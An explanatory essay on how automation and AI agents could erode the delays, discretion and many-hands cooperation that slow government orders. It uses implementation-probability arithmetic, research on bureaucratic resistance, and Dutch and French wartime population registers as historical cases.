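# Automated policy execution and the loss of implementation slack in government

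## What is implementation slack, and how do officials use it?

Implementation slack is the gap between an order from the top of a government and its effect on the people it concerns. It has three sources. First, orders take time to carry out. Months may pass after a president signs one before a pension office treats anyone differently because of it. Second, officials have discretion, meaning freedom to choose how, when or whether a rule applies to a case. Third, almost every order needs the cooperation of many people, any of whom may object, misunderstand it or do the job badly.

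Most of this slack is an unplanned result of the size of modern government. It delays good policies as well as bad ones, but it has also let officials weaken orders they thought unlawful or cruel. *Bureaucracy and Distrust*, Yong's study of the British civil service, cites scholars who now see the bureaucracy as a crucial check on the whims of charismatic politicians. Software does a growing share of the work that officials used to do. If it does that work without delay, discretion or the involvement of many people, an executive will face fewer obstacles, and the public may lose some protection. How much protection it loses depends on what the slack consisted of.

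### From a minister's order to a stopped payment

Suppose a minister decides that people who spend more than eight weeks a year abroad should lose a disability benefit.

The decision goes first to lawyers, who work out whether existing law allows the change and define "abroad" and "a year" in terms a court would accept. Several legal teams may have to agree on the text, which takes weeks. A narrower definition lets more people keep their money. In Britain, Yong explains, officials who doubt that a plan is lawful can take the question to the Law Officers, the government's senior legal advisers.

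Policy officials then write guidance for the staff who will apply the rule. They have to decide, for example, whether a hospital stay in Spain or a parent's funeral counts towards the eight weeks, and each decision affects who keeps the benefit. Drafts circulate among the legal, policy and operations teams until all three are satisfied.

Finance officials also choose which budget will fund the new checks and how soon the money arrives. The permanent secretary, the top official in a British ministry, answers personally to Parliament for the department's spending. If a proposal looks irregular, improper, unworkable or poor value for money, the permanent secretary can ask the minister for a formal direction before going ahead.

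Next, the benefits office has to find out who has been abroad. The border agency roughly knows, so the two agencies negotiate terms for sharing records, engineers match passport numbers to benefit numbers, and someone decides how close a match must be to count.

Caseworkers then open the files. One treats a missing return date as proof of absence, while another phones the claimant and learns that the airline cancelled the flight. There may be thousands of caseworkers, each with a backlog. Enforcement involves still more people, including payment staff who stop the money, collectors who chase overpayments and appeals officers who defend the decisions. Any of these officials can delay a hard case, agree to a lenient repayment plan or concede an appeal.

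Several of these steps are clearance points, where a separate person or body must agree before the policy can go on, and each additional one makes an order less likely to get through. In casework, the order has already passed, and officials use their discretion to decide what it means in practice. The political scientist Michael Lipsky called the services in which teachers, police officers and welfare workers deal directly with the public "street-level bureaucracy". He argued that these workers' decisions, routines and ways of coping with pressure "effectively become the public policies they carry out." Caseloads are too large for individual attention, so workers ration their time and sort people into types. Little of this is political, but some of it does harm. Lipsky observed that such services consistently favour some clients over others, whatever the official rules require.

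### Why the person at the top cannot simply insist

Economists call this difficulty a principal-agent problem. The person giving the orders (the principal) cannot watch everyone who carries them out (the agents), and the agents may want something else. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law paper, repeats the economist William Niskanen's list of officials' private aims: lighter workloads, promotion, prestige and job security.

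The small number of political appointees makes it hard to watch career officials closely. The America First Policy Institute's *Tales From the Swamp*, an advocacy paper critical of career officials who resisted President Trump, counts fewer than 3,800 political appointees among about 2.2 million civilian jobs in the US federal government, or roughly one for every 580 jobs. Presidents have added central review offices to extend their reach, but *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) notes that much of what agencies do is still outside presidential control because of its volume and complexity.

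### Open objection and covert resistance

Officials who disagree with an order can say so. In 2019 the British prime minister, Boris Johnson, and his chief adviser discussed ignoring an act of Parliament that required Johnson to ask the European Union for a delay to Brexit. Helen MacNamara, a senior civil servant, warned them that the civil service would not protect them, and Johnson eventually sent the request. Officials can also resign. Yong cites Elizabeth Wilmshurst, who left the Foreign Office in 2003 over the legal advice on invading Iraq, and Jonathan Jones, who resigned as Treasury Solicitor in 2020 over a bill that would have breached international law. Finally, officials can disclose information to Parliament, the press or the courts. Clive Ponting leaked government information "in the public interest" in the 1980s and was prosecuted under the Official Secrets Act but acquitted.

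Open resistance puts a disagreement on the record. Covert resistance means working against an order without openly refusing it, for example by delaying it or interpreting it narrowly. Rosemary O'Leary, a scholar of public administration, coined the term "guerrilla government" for public servants who work against their superiors' stated or implied wishes. Her list of methods includes stalling on a directive, letting a superior's mistake stand, obeying in public while disobeying in private, and leaking anonymously, which exposes the policy without identifying the official.

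All of this goes against the official ethic. The British Civil Service Code forbids officials to "frustrate the implementation of policies once decisions are taken," and Yong treats compliance as the normal response even when officials think a lawful instruction is plainly bad. Covert resistance therefore depends on deniability. If a lawyer spends three weeks on a clause out of dislike for the policy, a manager who looks at the file cannot tell whether the lawyer was stalling, being careful, or busy with two other bills.

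That cover lasts only while ordinary work is slow and uneven. If every other case in an office closes in four seconds, someone is likely to ask why one took a week.

Survey evidence from Brazil fits this account. For *Exit, Voice, and Sabotage*, Schuster, Mikkelsen and colleagues (2021) surveyed about 1,700 federal officials in 2017, under the deeply unpopular President Michel Temer. They asked the officials to imagine that management insisted on a policy the officials were convinced would seriously harm society. In that case, 64% said they would often or always try to talk management out of it, and 34% said they would quit. Fewer would resist in secret; 25% said they would privately disobey, and 24% said they would look for ways to undermine the policy inside their agency. Officials who felt closely supervised were less willing to sabotage, but supervision had no significant link with willingness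 to object or to quit. The percentages are rough, because the case was imagined and only 15% of the invited officials answered. The pattern still matters for automation, because software makes close supervision easier.

### One measurement of slack

Officials can deny that they are resisting a policy, which hides resistance from managers and researchers alike, so researchers look for signs of it in the pace of work. *Personnel is Policy* (Bellodi, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) found that when the career officials in charge of US federal regulations were politically misaligned with the president, the rules took longer to complete, were wordier, drew more negative comment from the public and more often ended up in court.

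The detailed figures come from slides that Bellodi, Morelli and colleagues (2025) presented in May 2025, so the later paper's estimates may differ somewhat. The data cover 35,657 rules and 14,848 officials from 1997 to 2023. The government's twice-yearly agenda of pending regulations names a contact for each rule. The researchers linked those names to personnel and voter registration records, which gave them a party affiliation for 56% of the officials.

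Comparing aligned officials with misaligned ones would mislead if agencies gave the hard rules to one group. The researchers therefore followed each rule through periods when its officials were aligned with the president and periods when they were not, and compared it with rules of the same age that the same agency had started in the same month. For other outcomes, they compared the same officials under presidents of different parties.

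In an average month, 3.8% of open rules were either published as final rules or withdrawn. Going from a wholly misaligned team to a wholly aligned one raised that share by 0.35 percentage points, or about 9% of the average. If a rule's monthly chance of completion stayed constant, this would shorten a wait of roughly two years by a little over two months. The increase came entirely from final publication, as withdrawals did not measurably change.

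The court figures cover 1,043 major rules, meaning rules with an estimated economic impact of at least $100 million. A quarter of them faced a legal challenge, and alignment lowered the chance of a challenge by 7 to 9 percentage points. A stricter comparison, within the same teams of officials, puts the reduction at 27.5 points, but it covers only 439 rules and is compatible with a reduction of about 9 to 46 points.

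So misalignment slows a president's rules by about a tenth but does not stop them. This average can hide a few rules that officials fought hard among many that they did not mind. Writing regulations is also slow work for specialists, very different from stopping payments or deleting records.

The delay also may not be resistance. An official who dislikes a policy may write it up badly without meaning to hinder it, which would also explain the lawsuits. Part of the delay arises on the president's own side. White House reviewers took 71 days on average to review major rules, and they took 7 to 14 days longer for teams that weren't aligned than for those that were, perhaps because they trusted the unaligned drafters less.

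Feinstein and Wood (2023) interpret slow rulemaking as caution. They compared agencies by the political distance between appointees and civil servants, and found that divided agencies took longer to make rules and considered more late comments. The extra time let appointees hear from outside experts they trusted. Divided agencies wrote fewer rules but completed their proposed rules as often as united agencies did, which is hard to reconcile with deliberate stalling. Staff shortages may also explain the slowness. Bednar (2025) used a survey of federal executives, more than 115 million personnel records and over 5,000 rulemakings, and concluded that presidents fail to carry out their agendas partly because agencies lack the capacity.

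Potter's *The Strategic Calculus of Bureaucratic Delay* provides the best evidence that officials delay on purpose. Potter studied more than 11,000 rules from 150 federal bureaus and found that agencies moved more slowly when the president, Congress or the courts were more likely to object to their rules. The complexity of the rules did not explain the slowdown. In her account, agencies were protecting their own rules by waiting for a friendlier political climate, which is different from obstructing a rule that the president wants.

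Direct evidence of covert resistance therefore remains limited, as one would expect, since officials who resist covertly try to make their conduct look normal. The reason for a delay may matter less to the public than its length. If an order is delayed for a month, a court or a newspaper has the same chance to notice it whether the office is short of lawyers or officials are deliberately stalling.

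### Three kinds of automation

An automated decision system is software that makes, or largely determines, an official decision about a person or organisation. The term covers technologies that remove different parts of implementation slack.

Ordinary rule-based software applies rules that people have written, such as stopping a payment when the border record shows more than 56 days abroad. It removes caseworkers' delay and discretion, and eliminates most of their jobs. It changes little about the earlier stages. Lawyers still draft, agencies still bargain over data, and somebody still has to translate "abroad" into code.

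In statistical scoring, a model built from past cases gives each claimant a number, such as the estimated chance that a claim is wrong. Staff or another program then act on the people who score above a threshold. Officials lose the discretion to choose whom to look at. If they still open the files, many officials remain involved, but they handle cases they did not pick.

AI agents are AI systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction between steps. An agent with the right access could draft the regulation, write the guidance, query the border records, answer claimants' letters and send the debt notices. This would extend automation to stages that rule-based software left to people.

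AI that can handle unforeseen cases also weakens an old reason for leaving officials discretion, which is that no set of instructions can cover every case, so someone has to interpret them. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, trace this reason to Lipsky and to the organisation theorist Herbert Simon. They add a second reason from the political theorist Bernardo Zacka, which is that officials differ in their moral outlook, and some will therefore question an instruction or blow the whistle. Better information processing cannot replace this variety. Schmitz and Bryson warn that if AI systems that resemble one another replace these officials, a bureaucracy may become much less able to resist extreme policies, including those adopted by legitimate means. They do not think this loss is inevitable, and would introduce AI only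 where it preserves the bureaucracy's capacity to resist.

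## How does the number of required agreements affect whether a policy happens?

In *Implementation*, first published in 1973, Pressman and Wildavsky (1984) calculated how much each extra clearance point lowers the chance that an order is carried out. They studied a jobs programme in Oakland, California, that had money and goodwill but created hardly any jobs.

### The Oakland jobs programme

In 1965 the US Congress funded public works to create jobs for the long-term unemployed. The Economic Development Administration (EDA), part of the Department of Commerce, concentrated on Oakland, where it had $23 million to spend. It planned to pay the Port of Oakland, a local public body, to build an aircraft maintenance hangar. The Port would lease the hangar to World Airways, which in return would hire unemployed local people, most of them from racial minorities. The EDA announced that the project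 would produce 3,000 jobs.

*The EDA in Oakland* (O'Toole, 2011) recounts that the prospects looked good because Congress had provided the money, local organisations seemed willing and there was little visible conflict. Problems arose over the details. The EDA wanted to be able to reclaim its money if World failed to hire the promised workers. World objected, and the EDA settled for a contract that only included a hiring plan. In 1968 the Port asked the EDA to cover a cost overrun of nearly $5 million. The EDA used the request to press World further on hiring, then turned the Port down in early 1969, when construction had still not begun.

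The training scheme went no better. It needed approval from World, the EDA, two other federal departments and a California state agency. After nearly two years of reviews and negotiations, the federal Department of Health, Education, and Welfare vetoed it. World later withdrew its hiring plan and offered one that promised fewer minority jobs. The architects did not get their contracts until mid-1971, five years after the announcement. By then the programme had spent about $10 million and created fewer than 100 jobs, few of which went to the long-term unemployed.

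Pressman and Wildavsky found 30 points in this history at which somebody had to make a decision. Most decisions needed the consent of more than one organisation, for a total of 70 clearances. They concluded that the causes of failure "were of a prosaic and everyday character", and named the underlying problem "the complexity of joint action".

### Multiplying the chances

Their model assumes that a policy needs *n* agreements, that each has the same probability *p* of being given, and that the result of one doesn't affect the others. The probability of getting all of them is then *p*^*n*. If each agreement has an 80% chance, a policy that needs two succeeds 64% of the time, and one that needs four succeeds 41% of the time.

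| Chance of agreement at each step | Chance of getting all 70 agreements | Number of agreements at which the chance falls below half |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.00000016 (1.6 in 10 million) | 4 |
| 0.90 | 0.0006 | 7 |
| 0.95 | 0.028 | 14 |
| 0.99 | 0.49 | 69 |

Small differences in *p*, the probability of agreement at each step, have a large effect over a long chain. Raising *p* from 0.95 to 0.99 would be hard to notice in a single meeting, but it makes success over 70 steps about 18 times as likely. For the policy to have an even chance of success, *p* must be slightly above 0.99 at every step.

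Pressman and Wildavsky concluded from this that we should normally expect that "new programs will fail to get off the ground" (quoted in Hayes's 2001 course notes, *Can Implementation Work?*). Yet governments run many programmes, so either the chance of agreement is usually very close to 1 or the formula leaves something out.

### Why programmes do better than the formula predicts

In *The Pressman-Wildavsky Paradox*, Elinor Bowen (1982) analyzed the puzzle with the same probability theory, but without assuming that each agreement is sought only once or that each answer is independent of the others. Successful implementation then looked far more likely, and her analysis pointed to tactics that people use in practice.

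Persistence is one way a policy can survive many required agreements. A minister who is refused can ask again next month. If each attempt has an 80% chance of success, the chance that three attempts all fail is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.008, so allowing three attempts raises the chance of agreement at that step to 0.992. Over 70 steps, this gives the policy about a 0.57 chance of getting through, compared with 1.6 in 10 million if each step allows only one attempt. Two attempts per step would give only about 0.06, and four would give 0.89. Asking again takes time, although a project that secured all 70 agreements with up to three attempts at each would need only about 86 attempts on average.

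This calculation overstates the benefit of retrying, because second answers often resemble first ones. If the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare vetoed a training plan because it thought the plan was bad, it would probably have vetoed the same plan again. Retrying works best when the first refusal was due to a busy week or a missing form.

Clearances can also go through in packages. If 70 items are bundled into 10 packages and each package has an 80% chance of approval, the chance that all 10 are approved is about 11%. This assumes that a package is as easy to approve as a single item, which may be optimistic, though people who dislike one item may accept it to get another.

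Bandwagon effects depend on the order in which organisations are asked to agree. Suppose the first five each have an 80% chance of agreeing, and once they have agreed, the other 65 each have a 99% chance because nobody wants to be the holdout. The chance that all 70 agree is then about 17%. A prominent early refusal could also lead others to refuse.

Bowen's list also includes cutting back the policy. The EDA did this when it gave up its power to reclaim the money. That got World's agreement but left the EDA with no way to make World hire anyone.

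In *Improbable Implementation*, Alexander (1989) tested how sensitive the model's results were and found that its supposed proof depended on its assumptions and computations. He also found no empirical basis for the probabilities. Pressman and Wildavsky counted 70 clearances in a real case, but nobody had measured how often a typical clearance succeeds, and the table above shows how much the result depends on that rate. Alexander also argued that the model fits only one special case among the many ways policies are carried out. He suggested that successful implementation may require organisations to depend on one another.

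Oakland fits the formula badly because its negotiations were linked. The same few organisations appeared repeatedly, and a quarrel in one negotiation spilled into the next. The EDA, for example, tied its answer on the Port's overrun to its bargaining with World. O'Toole remarks that Pressman and Wildavsky fitted their theoretical explanation to the story afterwards, so the case cannot also test the theory. Hupe (2011) describes in *The thesis of incongruent implementation* how researchers have since moved on to other variables that come between a government's intentions and its performance.

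The model therefore cannot predict whether a given programme will succeed, but it shows which quantities affect the outcome. The same quantities determine how much a government's need for cooperation protects the public from a bad order.

### The same arithmetic applied to refusal

Suppose an order is unlawful or cruel, and each of the *n* people needed to carry it out has a probability *q* of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody refuses is (1 − *q*)^*n*, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. This is Pressman and Wildavsky's formula again, but here the public may want an agreement to fail.

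With *q* at 2%, at least one person refuses about 76% of the time in a group of 70, but only about 10% of the time in a group of five. Even if very few officials are brave enough to refuse, a large group is likely to include one, and shrinking the group removes most of that protection.

Alexander's objection also applies to these figures, because nobody knows *q*, which must vary a great deal with the order. If *q* were 25%, the share of officials in the Brazilian survey who said they would privately disobey a seriously harmful policy, there would be a 76% chance that at least one of five people would refuse. But more people say they would disobey than actually do. If the true rate were one in a thousand, the chance of at least one refusal would be only 7%, even among 70 people.

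An official's refusal also may not stop an order from being carried out. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered the attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating Watergate. Richardson resigned instead, and his deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused. The next official in line, Robert Bork, dismissed Cox that evening. The refusals badly damaged Nixon politically, but they delayed the dismissal by only a few hours.

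If superiors can replace or bypass nine out of ten people who refuse, only a tenth of refusals hold, and the effective *q* in the formula falls from 2% to 0.2%. The chance that a refusal blocks the order then drops from 76% to 13% when 70 people must agree, and from 10% to 1% when five must agree.

The formula also assumes that one refusal stops the whole order. That may be true of a lawyer whose approval the order requires, but it isn't true of caseworkers who divide the files among themselves. If 70 caseworkers each have a 2% chance of refusing, then on average 1.4 of them refuse and 2% of the files go untouched until a manager reassigns them. This may matter a lot to the claimants in those files, but it has little effect on the policy as a whole.

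The arithmetic applies much better to disclosure than to obstruction. Any one of 70 people who know about an order can tell a journalist, and dismissing that person does not make the information secret again. So when a government cuts the number of people involved, it may lose more potential witnesses than people who could actually block the order.

The other weak assumption is that people decide independently. Colleagues talk to each other, take the same training and look to the same boss. Suppose the 70 people work in seven offices, and everyone follows the head of their own office. The chance of a refusal then falls from 76% to 13%, because there are only seven independent decisions. If all 70 follow one leader, the chance is 2%.

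Fewer people have to agree when one person holds several posts. Robert Moses, who directed much of New York's public building in the mid-twentieth century, held several public offices at once, so formally separate approvals could all come from him. Hayes writes that Moses could build almost anything his own way, and that critics called him unaccountable.

However, correlation can also make resistance stronger. If everyone in an office refuses the same order for the same reason, replacing one of them achieves nothing, because the replacement refuses too. Two groups can each refuse 2% of orders on average. In one, individuals object to many different orders, and their superiors work around them. In the other, everyone accepts the same 98 orders out of 100 and refuses the other two. Far fewer orders meet any refusal in the second group, but those refusals are much harder to overcome.

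### What automation changes

Automation can change the number of steps that require agreement, the chance of agreement at each step, how independent the steps are, and how long each one takes.

Automation most visibly changes the number of agreements a policy needs. In the disability benefit example, software replaces most of the caseworkers. Building it may take as many agreements as before, or more, since somebody has to pay for it, buy it and arrange access to the data. But most of those agreements are needed only once. A later minister who wants to cut the limit on time abroad from eight weeks to four may need little more than a change to the system's settings and rules. The first order might need the cooperation of 70 people and the second only five. Even if a government builds such a system slowly, with full scrutiny and for a modest purpose, later governments will need far fewer agreements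 to use it.

Automation also changes the chance of agreement. Ordinary rule-based software applies any policy its rules can express, so its *p* is 1 apart from faults and bad data. An AI agent might refuse some orders, depending on its training and instructions. The remaining officials may also be more likely to agree, because an executive who needs only five can choose them more carefully than one who needs 70. If the five are loyal enough that each has only a 0.5% chance of refusing, the chance that at least one refuses is about 2.5%.

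The effect on independence is less obvious, and with AI agents it may be the most important of the four. Suppose an agency replaces 65 of its 70 officials with 65 copies of one AI model, all with the same instructions. There are still 70 tasks, but because the copies share the same training, an order that one accepts will almost certainly be accepted by the rest. The copies therefore amount to a single step, which makes six independent steps with the five remaining officials. If each step has a 2% chance of refusal, the chance of at least one refusal is about 11.4%, compared with 76% for 70 separate people. If ordinary software that never refused had replaced the same 65 officials, the chance would be 9.6%, so the 65 copies add less than two percentage points.

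Copies of a model can give different answers, because their output usually contains some randomness and each copy may see a different part of the work. This variation helps the person giving the orders at least as much as it helps anyone who might object. If a model refuses a certain request half the time, ten runs have a 99.9% chance of producing at least one that complies. Bowen's persistence then takes almost no effort, because a fresh copy need not remember the earlier refusals and nobody has to resign.

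If the model instead refuses reliably, all 65 copies would stop at once, and swapping one copy for another would not help. This strong form of correlated refusal could be a firmer check than a few reluctant officials. But the government could remove it with one decision to switch models, as could the developer with one decision to change the model's training. Using models from several developers would restore some independence, though probably less than their number suggests, since developers often train on similar data and copy one another's methods. Schmitz and Bryson's worry about AI systems that resemble one another applies here, because the check depends on the number of different judgments, and adding copies does not increase that number.

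The number of required agreements also affects how long a policy takes, because delays add up when steps follow one another. Seventy clearances in sequence, at three weeks each, take 210 weeks, or about four years, even if everyone says yes. Steps that run at the same time take only as long as the slowest one. If 65 of the 70 clearances are automated and the other five still take three weeks each in sequence, the total falls to 15 weeks. If those five people can meet on the same afternoon, the order could take effect that night, before a court could normally hear a challenge.

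Speed also makes it easier for a minister to keep seeking approval from the officials who still have to agree. In a slow system, a minister who has to redraft an order after each refusal may run out of time before the next election. If AI can produce a new legal justification and a revised set of rules within an hour, the minister can put several versions to the same five people in a week. Because only one version has to get through, an official who wants to stop the order has to refuse all of them.

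## What did population registers and punched cards change in occupied Europe?

In 1940 Germany occupied Norway, the Netherlands, Belgium and much of France. From 1942 it deported Jews from these countries to camps in occupied Poland and murdered most of them. The deportations relied on thousands of clerks, police officers and railway workers, many of them citizens of the occupied countries, and on lists of names and addresses.

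*The Holocaust in Dutch Historiography* (The Low Countries, 2019) puts the share of Jews killed at over 70% in the Netherlands, about 40% in Belgium and Norway, and 25% in France. A common explanation for the high Dutch share is that the state kept unusually good population records. If that is right, good records can make up for a shortage of willing officials, and the public is less protected by an order needing many people to carry it out than the number of possible refusals suggests.

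### How a register and a tabulator work

A population register is a file with an entry for every resident, which officials update after each birth, marriage, move or death. Unlike a census, which describes the population on one date, a register gives current addresses, so an official looking for someone no longer has to question landlords and neighbours. If the entries also record religion, the official can list every member of a religious group in a town.

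The cards in a paper file can stand in only one order. If the file is arranged by name, clerks can find a person quickly, but they have to go through the whole file to find everyone in a certain street. They can get round this by copying each card into several files, each arranged differently.

Punched cards removed the need to keep copies of the same records in different orders. The American inventor Herman Hollerith developed the system, which the US census used in 1890. A clerk turned each answer on a form into a number and punched a hole in the matching place on a card. A German census card in the collection of the US Holocaust Memorial Museum has 60 numbered columns and 28 categories, including age, occupation, religion and number of children. The tabulating machine detected the holes and counted the cards with a given answer. With a sorting box, an operator could arrange the same cards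 by district in the morning and by occupation in the afternoon.

Punched-card machines took over counting and sorting. People still had to collect the forms, settle doubtful cases, punch the cards, correct mistakes and, if the aim was arrest, go to the address. Each of these tasks left some room for delay or leniency.

### The Dutch register and identity card

The Netherlands completed a comprehensive population register before the Germans arrived. *The Dark Side of Numbers* (Seltzer and Anderson, 2001), a review of how governments have misused population data, quotes the Dutch statistician H. W. Methorst, who in 1938 praised a system that would follow each person "from cradle to grave". He expected it to simplify municipal administration and improve social research. The occupiers had other aims, but the slow work of building the register had already been done for ordinary purposes, much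 as a new minister inherits a benefits system built under an earlier one.

The occupiers still had to find out who met their definition of Jewish, which depended on grandparents. In January 1941 Arthur Seyss-Inquart, the Austrian Nazi who governed the Netherlands, ordered everyone with at least one Jewish grandparent to register. Croes (2006) reports in *The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival* that hardly anyone is known to have refused. Of the 160,820 people who registered, the Nazis classed about 140,000 as Jews.

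Municipal officials copied the details onto their own register cards and sent the forms to the national inspectorate of population registers in The Hague, headed by the civil servant Jacob Lentz. His office typed two copies of a card index of Jews and gave one to the German agency that selected people for deportation. The typing took months, even with 25 typists from the Jewish Council, the body through which the Germans controlled the Jewish population. Some municipalities were also slow to send their forms. In August, Lentz (1941) complained in *Jacobus L. Lentz to Mayors and Commissioners of Municipalities* that forms had not reached him and that he could not tell how many people each municipality should have registered.

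According to Croes, the German Security Police began in January 1941 to order municipalities, province by province, to hand over lists of Jewish residents. They did not wait for the index, and they demanded new lists in 1942. A delay in The Hague gave little protection because every town hall could produce its own list.

Once the index existed, clerks could keep it accurate with little effort. Wimmer, the German commissioner for administration and justice, recommended it to all branches of the administration, the police and the courts. He pointed out that clerks could record changes of address quickly because the index was linked to the ordinary register.

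Lentz also designed the identity card that everyone aged 15 or over had to have from April 1941. According to Anne Frank House's *The Dutch government makes carrying an identity card compulsory*, it bore a photograph, a fingerprint and a unique number, and officials later stamped a large "J" on the cards of Jews. A police officer who doubted a card could check its number against the registers, so even an almost perfect forgery could fail if they had no matching entry. The safest forgeries needed a civil servant willing to add an invented person to the records.

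Skilled forgers could sometimes do without that help. The National Holocaust Museum's *Identity Cards and Forgeries* describes how Alice Cohn, a German Jewish graphic artist, saved hundreds of people by working with blank documents, exchanging photographs and altering details. Even so, the card let any officer on the street identify a Jew without local knowledge, and it made the few clerks with access to the registers far more valuable to the resistance.

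Officials also turned the records into "dot maps", which showed how many Jews lived in each district. In a note on Lentz's letter, the collector Michael Bulmash connects the maps with a report Lentz wrote in 1942. However, Lernen aus der Geschichte, a German history education site, credits the Amsterdam map of May 1941 to the city's statistics office. Seltzer and Anderson call figures for such small areas "mesodata". These figures don't name anyone, but police can use them to decide which streets to close off.

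Deportations began in July 1942 with written orders to report, which the police sent to individual addresses. About half the recipients ignored them, according to EHRI's *General Introduction Part II*, a comparison of three occupied countries by the historians Pim Griffioen and Ron Zeller for a European research network on the Holocaust. In September the Germans used regular Dutch police to arrest these people house by house. After a few weeks, as the officers grew reluctant, the Germans replaced them with special units of Dutch Nazis. The officers' reluctance did little to hinder the occupiers, because their replacements had the same addresses.

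### The attack on the Amsterdam registry

On the evening of 27 March 1943, nine members of a resistance group disguised themselves as police officers, overpowered the guards at Amsterdam's population registry and tried to destroy it. The group made false identity cards and wanted to remove the entries that could expose them. They emptied the filing cabinets on to the floor, soaked the papers in flammable liquid and set explosives (Anne Frank House, *The Resistance attacks the population register of Amsterdam*).

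Only about 15% of the data was lost completely. But the staff could not use the archive for a long time, and officials in contact with the resistance used the disorder to insert false entries. Someone betrayed the attackers, and on 2 July the Germans shot almost all of them and their helpers.

The attack on the Amsterdam registry came eight months after the deportations began, and the Germans already had their own copy of the index of Jews, so even a complete fire would not have deprived them of the information. It could have done more for people who had gone into hiding under false names, since police needed the registry to check their cards. False entries in the registry may have helped these people as much as the burned records did. Clerks could insert false entries because nobody expected the files to be in order, just as an official can stall without being noticed because government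 work is ordinarily slow.

### René Carmille and column 11

René Carmille, an army comptroller and punched-card enthusiast, was in charge of France's population files. In November 1940 he set up a demographic service under the Vichy government, which ran France in collaboration with Germany. The service later became the national statistical agency. Carmille secretly wanted to use its files to mobilise soldiers against the Germans. But Lang records in *Fichiers de population sous l'Occupation* that on 25 December 1940 the newspaper *L'Œuvre* described the service as a recruitment file in disguise.

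In July 1941 the service took a census of occupations in the unoccupied south. Question 11 was "Are you of the Jewish race?" Carmille also offered to process the separate census of Jews that Vichy had ordered. In a popular account, Carmille tampered with the machines so that they could never punch column 11, which was meant for the answer. The journalist Timandra Harkness repeats this but attributes it only to what "some say".

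Lévy (2020), in *Justice pour René Carmille*, defends Carmille warmly but describes delay and does not mention disabled machines. In this account, about 110,000 forms from the census of Jews went to the regional offices in Clermont-Ferrand and Limoges, and Carmille gave oral instructions to hold up the work. By the time the Germans arrested him in February 1944, the offices had produced only part of an anonymous table of numbers. Lévy adds that the answers to question 11 were used only to excuse from Vichy's compulsory youth camps some young men who had declared themselves Jewish, so someone must have been able to retrieve those answers.

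The speed of the machines also makes delay easier to believe. Harkness writes that one operator with Hollerith's early equipment could process 7,000 cards a day. At that rate, 110,000 cards would take about 16 working days. A delay of nearly three years must have come mostly from the work around the machines, such as coding answers, punching cards and correcting errors. Carmille controlled that work and could slow it without breaking anything. Oral instructions were safe because they left no written record, which also makes them hard for historians to verify.

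Carmille helped the resistance in other ways. Lévy credits him with passing models of Vichy's planned identity card to British intelligence, providing false papers and keeping identity numbers off the forms for compulsory labour in Germany. He died in the Dachau concentration camp in January 1945.

Carmille's service also built tools that made repression easier. It gave people 13-digit numbers that encoded their sex and their date and place of birth. By August 1941 its regional offices had nearly finished an index of everyone born in France since 1881. A memo of November 1941 assigned separate first digits to Jewish subjects in the colonies. Police and statisticians jointly drafted a law requiring French citizens to report every change of address. It took effect in March 1942, and the service collected reports on about 4.4 million people that year, or 11% of the population. Carmille needed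 current addresses to call up soldiers, but police could use the reports to track anyone. The historian Jean-Pierre Azéma and two colleagues later judged the law one of the most efficient means of Vichy repression.

The delays in issuing Vichy's identity card show how hard it is to tell sabotage from diligence. Vichy wanted the service to check every application against its index and add the number, which should have taken less than 20 days but took months. Three regional offices found about 15,000 faulty forms, and one département had only eight of the 20 stamping machines it needed. Marshal Pétain's wife received two different numbers. Some staff helped forgers, but much of the backlog arose because statisticians worked carefully. The cards still reached people whom Vichy wanted to watch. By August 1943, Jewish citizens in the Paris area were among the first to receive one, embossed with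 the word "Juif".

Seltzer and Anderson group Carmille with Lentz and several other statisticians who, in their view, acted mainly out of bureaucratic opportunism and professional zeal. That is a poor description of Carmille overall, given the delays and the clandestine work, but it does fit his readiness to build a national index under an authoritarian government and his trust that he could control how it was used.

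### The card file that the Paris police used

The Paris police built a card file of Jews without needing Carmille's machines. In September 1940 the German military ordered Jews in the occupied zone to register, and the French police collected the declarations. Mémoire d'Auschwitz (2022), a Belgian remembrance organisation, describes the file that a police official, André Tulard, built from them. It had about 600,000 cards in four parts, arranged by name, address, occupation and nationality. Tulard's clerks produced these arrangements by copying entries, whereas a tabulator would have sorted the cards. Blue cards were for French Jews, and orange and beige ones for foreign and stateless Jews. If each person had a card in every part, the file covered about 150,000 people.

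In July 1942 French police used lists from such files to arrest almost 13,000 Jews in the Paris region. The lists were poor because the police had cross-checked their files badly, and officers sometimes went looking for people who had been in detention since 1941, according to material from APHG, the French association of history and geography teachers, that draws on the historian Laurent Joly. Some police commissioners also released children if a relative who was not liable to arrest could take them in, but neither this leniency nor the errors prevented a mass arrest.

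This limits what Carmille's delay can have achieved. The delay denied the authorities an additional index, mainly of Jews in the south, and nobody can say how many arrests that prevented. But in August 1942, with the index unfinished, Vichy still handed over more than 10,000 foreign and stateless Jews from the unoccupied zone, because it had enough police to carry out the deportation with paper cards, even though many were out of date.

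### Why railway workers did not stop the trains

French railway workers never sabotaged a deportation train, according to Broch's *Professionalism in the Final Solution* (2014). Every train needed drivers, signal staff and yard workers, and a group that large ought to have included some people willing to stop one. Broch attributes the lack of sabotage to professional identities and values that had formed over many years and were hard to change, even under occupation. Manual workers, managers and Jewish employees of the railways all shared them.

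Railway workers did resist in other ways. Broch draws on a railway archive of sabotage between 1941 and 1944, and cites figures showing that arrests of railway workers rose from 163 in 1941 to 770 in 1944, although not all were for sabotage. In the autumn of 1942, underground leaflets urged railwaymen to oppose the departure of French workers to Germany. Some railway workers therefore had the skill and courage to disrupt traffic, but they did not disrupt the deportation of Jews. Fear, ignorance of the destination and the danger of wrecking a train full of prisoners may also have held them back.

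Railway workers had built their careers on keeping trains moving, so they shared a reason to move the next one. Because their decisions were not independent, the number of workers involved gave almost no protection against this particular order.

### Do registers explain who survived?

Seltzer and Anderson argue that the Dutch registers and identity cards played an important role in catching Jews. They write that Jewish refugees in the Netherlands, from Germany and elsewhere, had a lower death rate than Dutch Jews, and that the best explanation is that refugees avoided registration. This would be strong evidence, since both groups faced the same police.

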